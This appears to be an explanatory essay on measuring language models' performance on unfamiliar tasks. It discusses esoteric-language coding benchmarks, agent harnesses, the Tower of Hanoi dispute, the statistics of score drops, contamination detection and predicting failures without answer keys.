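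The May revision also gives an output cap of 32,000 tokens per reply. Many APIs count a model's hidden reasoning towards such a cap. If each symbol took one token, the 24,500-character program would use about three quarters of the cap, not counting any reasoning. Shorter solutions exist, and a single token can cover a run of identical symbols, so the cap probably did not cause most failures on easy problems, though it could have caused more on the harder ones.

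The programming language Whitespace is the clearest case of a problem with the test. Every model scored 0% in it, which Sharma and Chopra attribute to the scarcity of training data. They checked that the models' tokenisers could represent Whitespace programs, and found that the models kept adding visible text, such as an introductory sentence, even when told not to. The revised paper says that a Whitespace interpreter should ignore visible characters, but its error analysis describes the benchmark's interpreter rejecting programs for containing them. Many of these programs would have failed anyway, because the spaces in an English sentence count as commands. Either way, the score depends on whether a chat model can reply with only blank space, so a zero is poor evidence about the model's reasoning.

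### The same problems with a computer

The follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), gave the problems to six agents, which are models that can take actions through software tools. It covered four of the languages and left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

Each agent worked through all 80 problems of a language in one session. It could write files, keep them for later problems, and run programs as often as it liked. It then had three chances to submit each solution to six hidden tests. These are the percentages solved:

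| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

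In two more sessions for each agent and language, the results differed by at most two problems. The same six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, so the unfamiliar languages showed differences between them that a familiar test had not.

The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. To add two integers, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck. In Python it could name each byte, keep track of its position on the tape and reuse the code for carrying digits. The generated program had 24,500 characters, and Opus 4.6 kept the generator for later problems. Sharma and colleagues call this approach metaprogramming, and their instructions had not suggested it.

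Weaker agents gained little from a written description of the strategy, but some gained much more from working code. With a small library of Python functions for building generators, Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 to 64 solved problems in Brainfuck, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. The library contained no solutions, but it supplied the digit arithmetic that makes Brainfuck laborious. Sonnet's original score of 15% was therefore a poor guide to what it could do with help. Elicitation is testers' term for drawing out a model's best performance through the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing effort.

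Elicitation depends partly on the harness, the software around the model in a test. Sharma and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in a different harness on Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and each solved only one or two fewer problems per language. The effect may be larger elsewhere. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in building financial spreadsheets, lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% in the coding tool Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. Chance could explain much of that difference, which is 16 tasks against 8, but evaluators should still report the harness as well as the model with each score.

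### From 2 problems to 79

The scores for Brainfuck seem to show one model improving as the test gives it more to work with:

| Condition | Study | Solved out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, no feedback | *EsoLang-Bench* | 2 (2.5%) |
| Up to five rounds of feedback | *EsoLang-Bench* | 5 (6.2%) |
| Agent writing Brainfuck directly | Follow-up | 29 (36.3%) |
| Agent free to write a generator | Follow-up | 79 (98.8%) |

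The first two scores may not be from GPT-5.4. The May revision attributes them to GPT-5.4, but the March version attributes the same scores to GPT-5.2. The eight GPT scores that both versions report for Brainfuck and Befunge-98 are identical, although the versions name different models and randomness settings. A new run would be very unlikely to reproduce every count. The rise from 5 problems to 29 may therefore be partly due to a change of model.

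Even if the model was the same, several conditions changed between the second and third rows. The agent could carry notes and files from one problem to the next, while the earlier test treated each problem separately. It had as many turns as it needed, with up to 32,000 tokens for each. Its reference card included ready-made Brainfuck patterns and a warning about the most common mistake. However, the earlier test gave more generous feedback, which showed the inputs and expected outputs of the tests used for scoring. The agents never saw these.

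The interpreters may have differed too. A sample Shakespeare solution in the May revision contains the line "You are 72.", but the follow-up's reference card lists that line as invalid.

The step from 29 problems to 79 is a better comparison, since both scores come from the same study and model. Opus 4.6 made a similar jump, from 27 to 64. The benefit did not depend on Python, as GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript generators and 79 with Rust generators. But to prevent agents from using a generator, Sharma and colleagues also took away the shell, the command line agents use to run programs, so the loss of 50 problems may come partly from less testing. Their web summary reports that the ban on generators had hardly any effect in Whitespace and Shakespeare. This is puzzling for Whitespace, because the paper describes Opus 4.6 building a generator before its first problem in that language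 and using it from then on.

To find out what caused the improvement, a tester would keep the model and documentation the same and add one thing at a time: feedback, then more rounds, then persistent files, then permission to use a generator.

By using a generator, the agent turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, much as GPT-4 did in 2023 when it converted base-9 numbers to decimal. Human programmers do the same when they use a compiler. The 98.8% score therefore shows that GPT-5.4 can avoid having to write an unfamiliar language directly, while the 29 problems are the better estimate of how well it writes one.

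### The Tower of Hanoi

A similar dispute had followed *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help.

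Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He later described it as a joke that had gone viral and acknowledged errors in it. Two of its objections were still worth checking. The first was that the models had no room to answer, since the shortest solution for n disks takes

2ⁿ − 1 moves

and the test required a full list. If each move takes about ten tokens, 10 disks need about 10,000 tokens, 12 need 41,000 and 13 need 82,000. Claude and DeepSeek could use 64,000. The limit therefore makes 13 disks impossible, but the models were already failing at around ten.

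A small, constant error rate explains more of the pattern. Suppose a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. It will solve the 7-disk puzzle (127 moves) 88% of the time, the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time. The score collapses even though the model's skill at each move is constant. A model that knows the algorithm can still make these errors.

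Lawsen's second objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross in a boat and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple test included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure.

Claude also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, so unsolvable cases don't explain all the failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that examples with more than two pairs are rare on the web. That is doubtful, since the three-pair puzzle is a classic about jealous husbands, though the version with actors and agents may be rare.

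*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests. When the river crossings were all solvable, models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution a few steps at a time. The original result therefore reflected both a fault in the test and a real weakness of those models in that set-up.

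Better harnesses have since overcome the weakness. Lawsen had reported that models could write a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, with the small model GPT-4.1 mini. They asked for one move per request, gave the model the rule for choosing it, and took a vote among several replies. This shows that a model can reliably carry out a very long procedure with enough support, but not whether it could have found the procedure itself.

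### Letter strings in an altered alphabet

An earlier exchange about analogy problems was mainly about the role of tools. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such problems about as well as people or better.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with altered alphabets in early 2024. The prompt showed the new alphabet. In one type of problem, the last letter of a string is replaced by the next letter in the alphabet. If e and m trade places, for example, "a b c d" becomes "a b c m", and "i j k l" becomes "i j k e". People's accuracy stayed high, but the models' fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' skill at analogy was less general than people's.

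Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems also require a model to work out each letter's position in a list, and that language models count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the problems about as well as people did. In their view, GPT-4 could already reason by analogy and needed help only with the counting.

Lewis and Mitchell had partly anticipated this objection by asking the models which letter comes before or after a given one in the new alphabet, and the models mostly answered correctly. But finding one neighbour is easier than finding several while also working out a rule. A closer control would be to ask for the successors of four letters at once, with no analogy to solve. If GPT-4 failed this task as often as it failed the analogies, Webb and colleagues would have the better explanation.

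The two sides' results are compatible. GPT-4 without code did much worse with an unfamiliar alphabet, which is an OOD weakness by the definition used here. The result with code suggests that the weakness was in keeping track of an unfamiliar order. Later models vary on a similar test. When Ma and colleagues replaced the symbols in their puzzles, GPT-5's score fell far more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

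### What to check before calling a drop a weakness

A tester should first make sure that every problem can be solved under the exact rules of the test. The best evidence is a worked solution that passes the test's own scoring. Sharma and Chopra had written solutions for most of their problems but not all. GPT-5.4 later solved almost every problem in four of the languages, which showed that those problems were solvable. Where writing solutions is impractical, people can at least read the tasks. For *Research Update* (2025), researchers at the evaluation organisation METR read every task in a test of coding agents and judged that none required private information. Reading a task is weaker evidence than solving it, as the faults that went unnoticed in SWE-bench Verified show.

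The output cap also has to leave the model enough room to answer. The tester can add a generous allowance for reasoning to the length of a known solution and compare the total with the cap. A script can then use the stop reason in each reply to count how many replies hit the cap. If many did, the tester should raise the cap or ask for a shorter form of answer, such as a program that prints the moves.

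The matched control comes next, and it should take as many steps and as much writing as the unfamiliar version. The Python control in *EsoLang-Bench* required the same algorithms, but its programs were not matched for length or fragility. Reading a sample of failures helps to show what a control has missed. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish programs that give wrong output from programs that fail to run. Most of the GPT model's Brainfuck programs were valid but gave wrong output, whereas 90% to 100% of its Whitespace and Unlambda programs failed to run.

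Repeated attempts separate a skill that is missing from one that is unreliable. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will still fail all eight attempts 17% of the time, so eight failures on one problem don't prove that the model can't solve it. Failures across many problems are stronger evidence. The May revision of *EsoLang-Bench* reports eight attempts per problem, and in three of the five languages no model solved anything. However, the fault in handling Whitespace would have affected all eight attempts, so repeating them could not correct for it.

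Finally, the tester should run both the familiar and the unfamiliar version with tools on and with tools off. For GPT-5.4, the published results for Brainfuck fill three of the four cells:

| | Python | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|
| Tools off | 100% | 2.5%, possibly from GPT-5.2 |
| Tools on | Not tested | 98.8% |

The missing Python score is probably close to 100%, since the problems are easy in Python. The score would be more informative for weaker agents, because a low one would be evidence of a problem with the harness rather than the language.

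### When the model will have no tools

The tool-free result still matters even though tools can remove the drop. Tools take time and cost money, and many products send a model one request and use whatever comes back. For example, a company might ask a model for settings in the company's private configuration language and give it no way to run them. That company should expect a result closer to the 2.5% scored after one reply than to the 98.8% scored after a long session with an interpreter.

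The agents' success depended on running their programs in an interpreter to find out when one was wrong. Many unfamiliar tasks have no equivalent check. For example, a model that advises on a law passed last month can't test its advice this way.

A company that uses coding agents would learn little from a test that allows only one reply, and might reject a model that would do the work well. The test conditions should therefore match the intended use, and the conclusion should name them. For example, "GPT-5.4 solved 29 of 80 problems when it had to write Brainfuck directly, without a shell" is accurate and useful, whereas "GPT-5.4 can't program in Brainfuck" is false.

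A weakness that remains when the model has tools is harder to attribute to the test set-up. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 4 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with unlimited runs and three submissions per problem, and 7 with the library of helper code. Kimi K2.5 also solved 4 (5%), compared with 98.8% in the earlier Python control, though the follow-up's settings list the identifier of an older Kimi model.

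## How many questions does it take to tell a real drop from noise?

Suppose a model correctly answers 92% of a set of public questions and 88% of a new set. Other questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores, so the four-point drop may be due to chance. Whether a tester can rule that out depends mainly on the number of questions, and also on whether the two sets share questions and whether some questions are near-copies of others.

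### The error in a score and in a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar questions. The tester wants to know the model's accuracy on the whole collection, and the standard error (SE) measures how far a sample's score typically lies from it. For an accuracy p on n independent questions,

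SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 questions, this is 0.86 points for a score of 92% and 1.03 points for 88%. If the two sets contain different questions, their errors are independent and combine as

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

which gives 1.34 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value, and intervals built this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. The interval for the drop therefore runs from 1.4 to 6.6 points. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

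With only 100 questions in each set, the standard error is 4.2 points and the interval runs from about −4 to 12. The same two scores are now consistent with a slight improvement, no change or a large drop.

### The same questions in two forms

A tester who alters existing questions can compare the two forms of each one. Here are invented results for 200 questions:

| | Changed form right | Changed form wrong |
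|---|---|---|
| Original right | 140 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 14 | 16 |

The model answered 170 originals correctly (85%) and 154 changed questions (77%), a drop of 8 points. The 140 questions it got right twice and the 16 it got wrong twice add equally to both scores, so the drop comes entirely from the other 44. If b is the number right only in the original form and c the number right only in the changed form,

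drop = (b − c) / n = (30 − 14) / 200 = 0.08

To find the standard error, give each question a difference of 1, −1 or 0. The average of the squared differences is (b + c)/n, and subtracting the square of the average difference gives their variance. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(44 − 1.28) / 200

or 3.27 points, so the interval is 1.6 to 14.4. Treating the two forms as unrelated sets would have given a wider interval, from 0.4 to 15.6. Pairing helps because a question that is hard in one form tends to be hard in the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out.

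McNemar's test uses only the 44 questions whose result changed. If the alteration had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 16 / √44 = 2.41

Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time (p = 0.016). The exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly, gives p = 0.023. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious and recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed outcome. The mid-p version kept the false-alarm rate below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined, and here it also gives p = 0.016.

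That result is less convincing if the tester tried 20 kinds of change and reported only this one. Even if none of the changes had any effect, 20 independent tests would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of giving at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0025. Rankings of models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, reanalyses one public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not significant after correction.

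### Planning the size of a test

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real drop of a given size. Testers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of questions they need is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

where δ is the drop and V is the variance of the difference for one question. To detect a fall from 92% to 88% with different questions in each set, a tester needs about 880 questions per set. With 100 per set, the test would detect the fall only about one time in six.

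The requirement grows quickly for smaller drops. The following figures assume a familiar score of 85% and, for the paired design, that the result changes on 22% of questions, as in the example above:

| Real drop | Different questions: number in each set | Paired questions: number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 370 | 260 |
| 4 points | 1,380 | 1,070 |
| 2 points | 5,270 | 4,310 |

Under somewhat more favourable assumptions, Miller calculates that about 970 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models, and suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000.

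### Several answers to each question

A model may answer the same question correctly on one call and wrongly on the next, so some of the 44 changed results may have nothing to do with the alteration. Sending the unchanged questions twice shows how many results change anyway. The tester can also collect K answers to each question and average them, which gives the score a variance of

(V_q + V_a / K) / n

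Here V_q is the variation between questions in the model's chance of being right, and V_a is the average random variation between answers to the same question. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the V_a term. In an example from Miller, the chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V_q is 1/12 and V_a is 1/6. Collecting four answers per question instead of one cuts the standard error by 29%, and even an unlimited number would cut it by only 42%.

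New questions reduce both parts. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and one answer to each from both models, the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question reduce this to 7.5 points, while using the same number of calls on 1,980 different questions would reduce it to about 4.2. Repeated answers are therefore most useful when good questions are scarce, and the tester must average them within each question instead of counting them as 1,980 independent results.

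Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the API's randomness setting, just to make answers more consistent. Doing so can also change the expected score. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across a set of questions. Its expected score is 67%. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, and the expected score rises to 75%. That score is useful only if customers will use the same setting.

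### Variants of the same template

Generating ten versions of each question doesn't make a test ten times as informative. A model that can solve one version can usually solve the others, so their results are not independent. If a test has m variants of each template, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between variants of the same template. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any two questions, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together.

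Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect by running a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, on GSM-Symbolic. The standard deviation of the score between samples was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, so those 100 problems measured the score about as precisely as 13 independent ones would.

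The correlation depends on the model and the test, so a tester should estimate it from similar results instead of using the GSM-Symbolic figure. For coding tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a typical value of only 0.034.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. If every template has the same number of variants, the tester can get nearly the same result by calculating the average drop for each template and treating it as one observation.

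Neither approach works well with very few templates, because a small set gives little evidence of how much templates differ. Resampling whole templates from Qiu's set of ten gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. Adding templates helps more than adding variants. At a correlation of 0.74, going from 5 to 10 variants per template reduces the standard error by only about 2%.

### When the usual formula fails

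The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this approximation for tests with thousands of questions but argue against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

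That average shortfall is modest, but the formula fails badly when a model gets almost everything right. If it answers all 20 questions in a small test correctly, the standard error is zero, as if the tester could be certain that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from

n / (n + 1.96²) = 20 / 23.84, or 84%,

to 100%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, and its lower limit here is also about 84%. Both are easy to calculate, so there is little reason to use the normal formula on a small test.

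### Was the unfamiliar test simply harder?

A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the new questions may still be harder. One way to check is to give both sets to people and see how much their scores fall. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, did this with SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. They followed the original procedure to write new questions about three other kinds of text and tested over 100 models. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500. The scores measure how well an answer's words overlap with the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100:

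| Source of the text | Average drop for models | Average drop for people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 14.4 |

If the human drop is a fair measure of added difficulty, the last column estimates how much the models lost to unfamiliarity. These models date from 2020 or earlier, so the numbers do not describe current ones, but the method still works. Its main weakness is that unfamiliarity can lower people's scores too. For example, most people are far more used to base 10 than to base 9, so their drop on base-9 sums would not measure difficulty alone.

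### Comparing the drop with other models

Other language models are cheaper to test than people, but their drops are hard to compare if they start from different scores. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second still has the higher score on the unfamiliar test, but it has lost much more. To separate the two effects, they define

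effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies on the familiar and unfamiliar tests. The function β gives the unfamiliar score that an ordinary model with the same familiar score would be expected to get. A negative result means that the model did worse than expected.

This requires a predictable relationship between the two scores, which exists for many image tests. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted the scores of hundreds of image models and found that they often lay almost exactly on a straight line, once the axes were rescaled to account for accuracy's limit of 100%. For 1,060 models tested on a standard image set and a careful reproduction of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. The SQuAD models also lay close to straight lines, even without rescaling.

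Suppose the line for a group of reference models shows that the unfamiliar questions cut the odds of a correct answer by a quarter. A model that scores 80% on the familiar test has odds of 4 to 1, so it should fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. A score of 92% means odds of 11.5 to 1, which should fall to about 8.6 to 1, or 89.6%. The model at the start of this section scored 88% on the unfamiliar questions, so its effective robustness is −1.6 points. With 1,000 questions in each set, the margin of error on that figure is about 3 points, even if the line is exact. The four-point drop is therefore probably real, but there is no good evidence that this model handles the unfamiliar questions worse than the reference models do.

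The linear relationship between scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs doesn't always hold. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, models that scored 95% on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better scores on familiar inputs do worse on unfamiliar ones.

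Differences in training data are a particular problem for hosted models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that image models trained on web data seemed unusually robust when the only familiar test was ImageNet, a standard image collection. Much of that advantage disappeared when the measure accounted for the different training data. Similarly, a "familiar" test may be much more familiar to one hosted language model than to another.

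### How ConStat works

A similar comparison can reveal whether a model's score on a public test is too high. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect, as a high score that does not carry over to similar questions. Their method needs only scores, so it works through an API:

1. Run the target model and a varied group of reference models on the public test and on a similar second test. The study used 20 reference models and added an imaginary one that guesses at random.
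2. Rank the reference models on each test and match the scores that have the same rank. Fit a smooth curve H through these pairs.
3. Use the curve to predict the target's score on the public test from its score on the second one.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score: δ = S_public − H(S_second).
5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to find how large δ could be by chance.

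In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the second test, which corresponds to 37% on the harder public test. Its actual public score is 72%, so δ is 35 points. Comparing 72% directly with 60% would have suggested inflation of only 12 points.

Dekoninck and colleagues checked ConStat on 61 models that they had deliberately trained on test questions or rewordings of them. With newly generated questions as the second test, it detected 60 of the models. They applied it to public models and estimated that the open model Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored about 8 points too high on GSM8K. They note that Zhang and colleagues had no such statistical test for GSM1k, and that slight differences between GSM1k and GSM8K might explain part of the drops.

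The choice of second test matters. When MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, was the second test, the small model Phi-2 appeared to score 39 points too high on GSM8K. But Phi-2 could write out its reasoning on GSM8K, while on MathQA it had to choose an option with a single token. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference, along with Phi-2's training in reasoning, explains the result.

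### When the reference models share the problem

If every reference model has seen the public questions, the curve includes the benefit of seeing them. For example, if leaked questions raised every model's public score by 6 points, including the target's, the prediction would also be 6 points too high, and δ would be zero. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others and removed one suspicious model, but this check can't detect contamination that all the models share equally.

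Comparing a model only with other models also hides any weakness they share. All the models that Wu and colleagues tested in 2023 did worse under altered rules, so comparing one of them only with the others would have hidden much of the effect. A tester should therefore report the plain drop as well as the drop relative to other models, even though the plain drop includes any added difficulty.

Scores near 100% can make both the effect of contamination and large differences in reliability hard to measure. Three of the deliberately contaminated models reached a perfect score on the leaked questions, which limited how far contamination could raise their scores, and ConStat overestimated the effect. A model that fails one question in 100 fails ten times as often as one that fails one in 1,000, but on a test of 100 questions their expected scores differ by less than one question. Harder questions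 can reveal such differences, as they did for o1-preview on sorting and ciphers.

### A test with no failures

A model that makes no mistakes on an unfamiliar test may still have a weakness too rare for the test to reveal. If it fails on a share p of such questions, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

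(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 questions without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To claim a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the tester would need about 30,000 questions without a failure. Both limits come from dividing 3 by the number of questions, an approximation that works well for more than about 30 questions.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not prove a treatment is safe, and advises reviewers to consider how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. Similarly, if an automatic grader catches only half of the model's mistakes, the bound doubles to 6/n.

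The 1% limit also applies only to the kind of question the tester sampled. If the 300 questions were about English tenancy law, the limit does not cover the same questions in Faroese or questions about a law passed after the test. If the 300 questions were 30 variants of each of 10 templates, the tester may have little more than 10 independent results, and the limit would be closer to 30% than to 1%.

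## Can failures be predicted when there is no answer key?

Counting a model's errors requires correct answers, which can be expensive to get for unfamiliar questions. A company that plans to use a model for tenancy advice might have 5,000 customer questions and a lawyer with time to mark the answers to 200. For the other 4,800, a tester can look for signs of doubt, meaning that the model changes its answer when asked again or reports low confidence. This assumes that models show more doubt on the kinds of questions they answer less accurately.

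Suppose a customer asks, "How much notice must I give to end the lease on my garage?" The tester doesn't know the answer but can collect four signals from text alone.

### Agreement across repeated answers

The tester sends the question ten times in separate conversations, at a temperature above zero. Grouped by meaning, six replies give three months, three give one month and one gives six months. The share of replies that give the most common answer, here 60%, is called self-consistency.

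Comparing exact wording would miss that "three months" and "a quarter of a year" are the same answer. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar addressed this in 2023 with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the replies spread across different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a version that needs only the text:

1. Collect K replies to the same question.
2. Use a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and group two replies together if each implies the other.
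3. Calculate each group's share of the replies, p_k = (replies in group k) / K.
4. Combine the shares:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

With natural logarithms, the garage question scores 0.90 on a scale from 0, when all ten replies have the same meaning, to 2.30, when all ten have different meanings. *OpenHalDet* (2026) instead weights each reply by the probability the model assigned it, which requires log-probabilities. For long replies, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) checks one claim at a time by sorting 25 new replies into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

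All these requests cost money. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) introduces a statistical method that needs 41% fewer replies on average for the same performance.

Repeated answers also set an upper limit on accuracy. If a question has one correct answer, at most one group of matching replies can be right, so at least four of the ten replies about the garage are wrong. If the largest group averages 72% of the replies across a set of such questions, no more than 72% of all replies can be correct. Repeated answers set no lower limit, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

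### Consistency under harmless changes

Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. A tester may not know the sine of an angle x, for example, but does know that sin(x) must equal sin(π − x). For a language model, the procedure is:

1. Ask the original question.
2. Ask a second version whose answer has a known relation to the first. A reworded or translated question about the garage should get the same answer.
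3. Check whether the two replies fit together.

This test requires only a known relation between the correct answers to two versions of a question, whereas the perturbations described earlier had a known correct answer. If that relation holds, at least one reply is wrong whenever the model's two replies don't match it. The error rate across both versions is therefore at least half the mismatch rate.

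Comparing a model's answers to two forms of the same question can miss many errors. In the previous section's invented results for 200 paired questions, the model got one form right and the other wrong on 44 questions. Even without an answer key, those disagreements would show that at least 11% of the 400 answers were wrong, but the actual error rate was 19%. The other errors came from 16 questions that the model got wrong in both forms, which the comparison would detect only if the two wrong answers differed.

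The relation has to be correct too. A tester might assume that giving notice a month later ends the lease a month later, but this is wrong if leases can end only on fixed dates. Automatic rewriting can introduce the same kind of error, as the recreated *GSM-Symbolic* test showed.

### Stated confidence

The tester can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100%. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If a model stayed calibrated on unfamiliar questions, its average confidence would be an estimate of its accuracy on them.

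Models often overstate their confidence. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, found that they did so consistently on short factual questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Long Phan and colleagues, collected models' confidence ratings on very hard academic questions. The leading models of early 2025 got fewer than one in ten right, with calibration errors above 70%. However, the exam was built from questions that leading models had failed, so even a model that was calibrated overall would have looked overconfident.

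A model's overconfidence can grow on unfamiliar questions, so a tester cannot reliably correct for it by measuring it on familiar questions and subtracting it. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on familiar questions and gets 88% right, then reports 85% confidence on unfamiliar ones and gets 60% right. Accuracy has fallen by 28 points, but without an answer key the tester sees only the 5-point drop in confidence.

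### Answers to follow-up questions

Asking a model many questions may reveal more than asking it once how confident it is. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) followed each answer with about 50 yes-or-no questions. They wrote some themselves, such as "Would you change your answer?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" GPT-4 wrote 40 more, many of which have little to do with the answer, such as "Do you have a personality?" and "Can you detect sarcasm in text?"

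For the garage question, the method works like this:

1. Record the model's answer, "three months".
2. Send the question, that answer and one follow-up question, and record the probability that the next token is "yes" rather than "no".
3. Repeat this for every follow-up question. The probabilities z₁, z₂, … are the features.
4. Combine them in a linear predictor:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …)))

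The weights β come from questions whose answers the tester has already marked, so this method still needs an answer key for some other set of questions. Sam and colleagues trained on up to 5,000 marked examples, or 1,000 for the GPT models and the largest Llama model.

If the API returns no probabilities, the tester can ask each follow-up question k times and use the share of "yes" replies. Sam and colleagues show that the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to

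1/√n + √n/k

where n is the number of training questions, so k has to grow faster than √n. In practice, they found that sampling lowered the predictor's AUC by less than 2 points. Here AUC measures how well the predictor ranks correct answers above wrong ones, with 0.5 for guessing.

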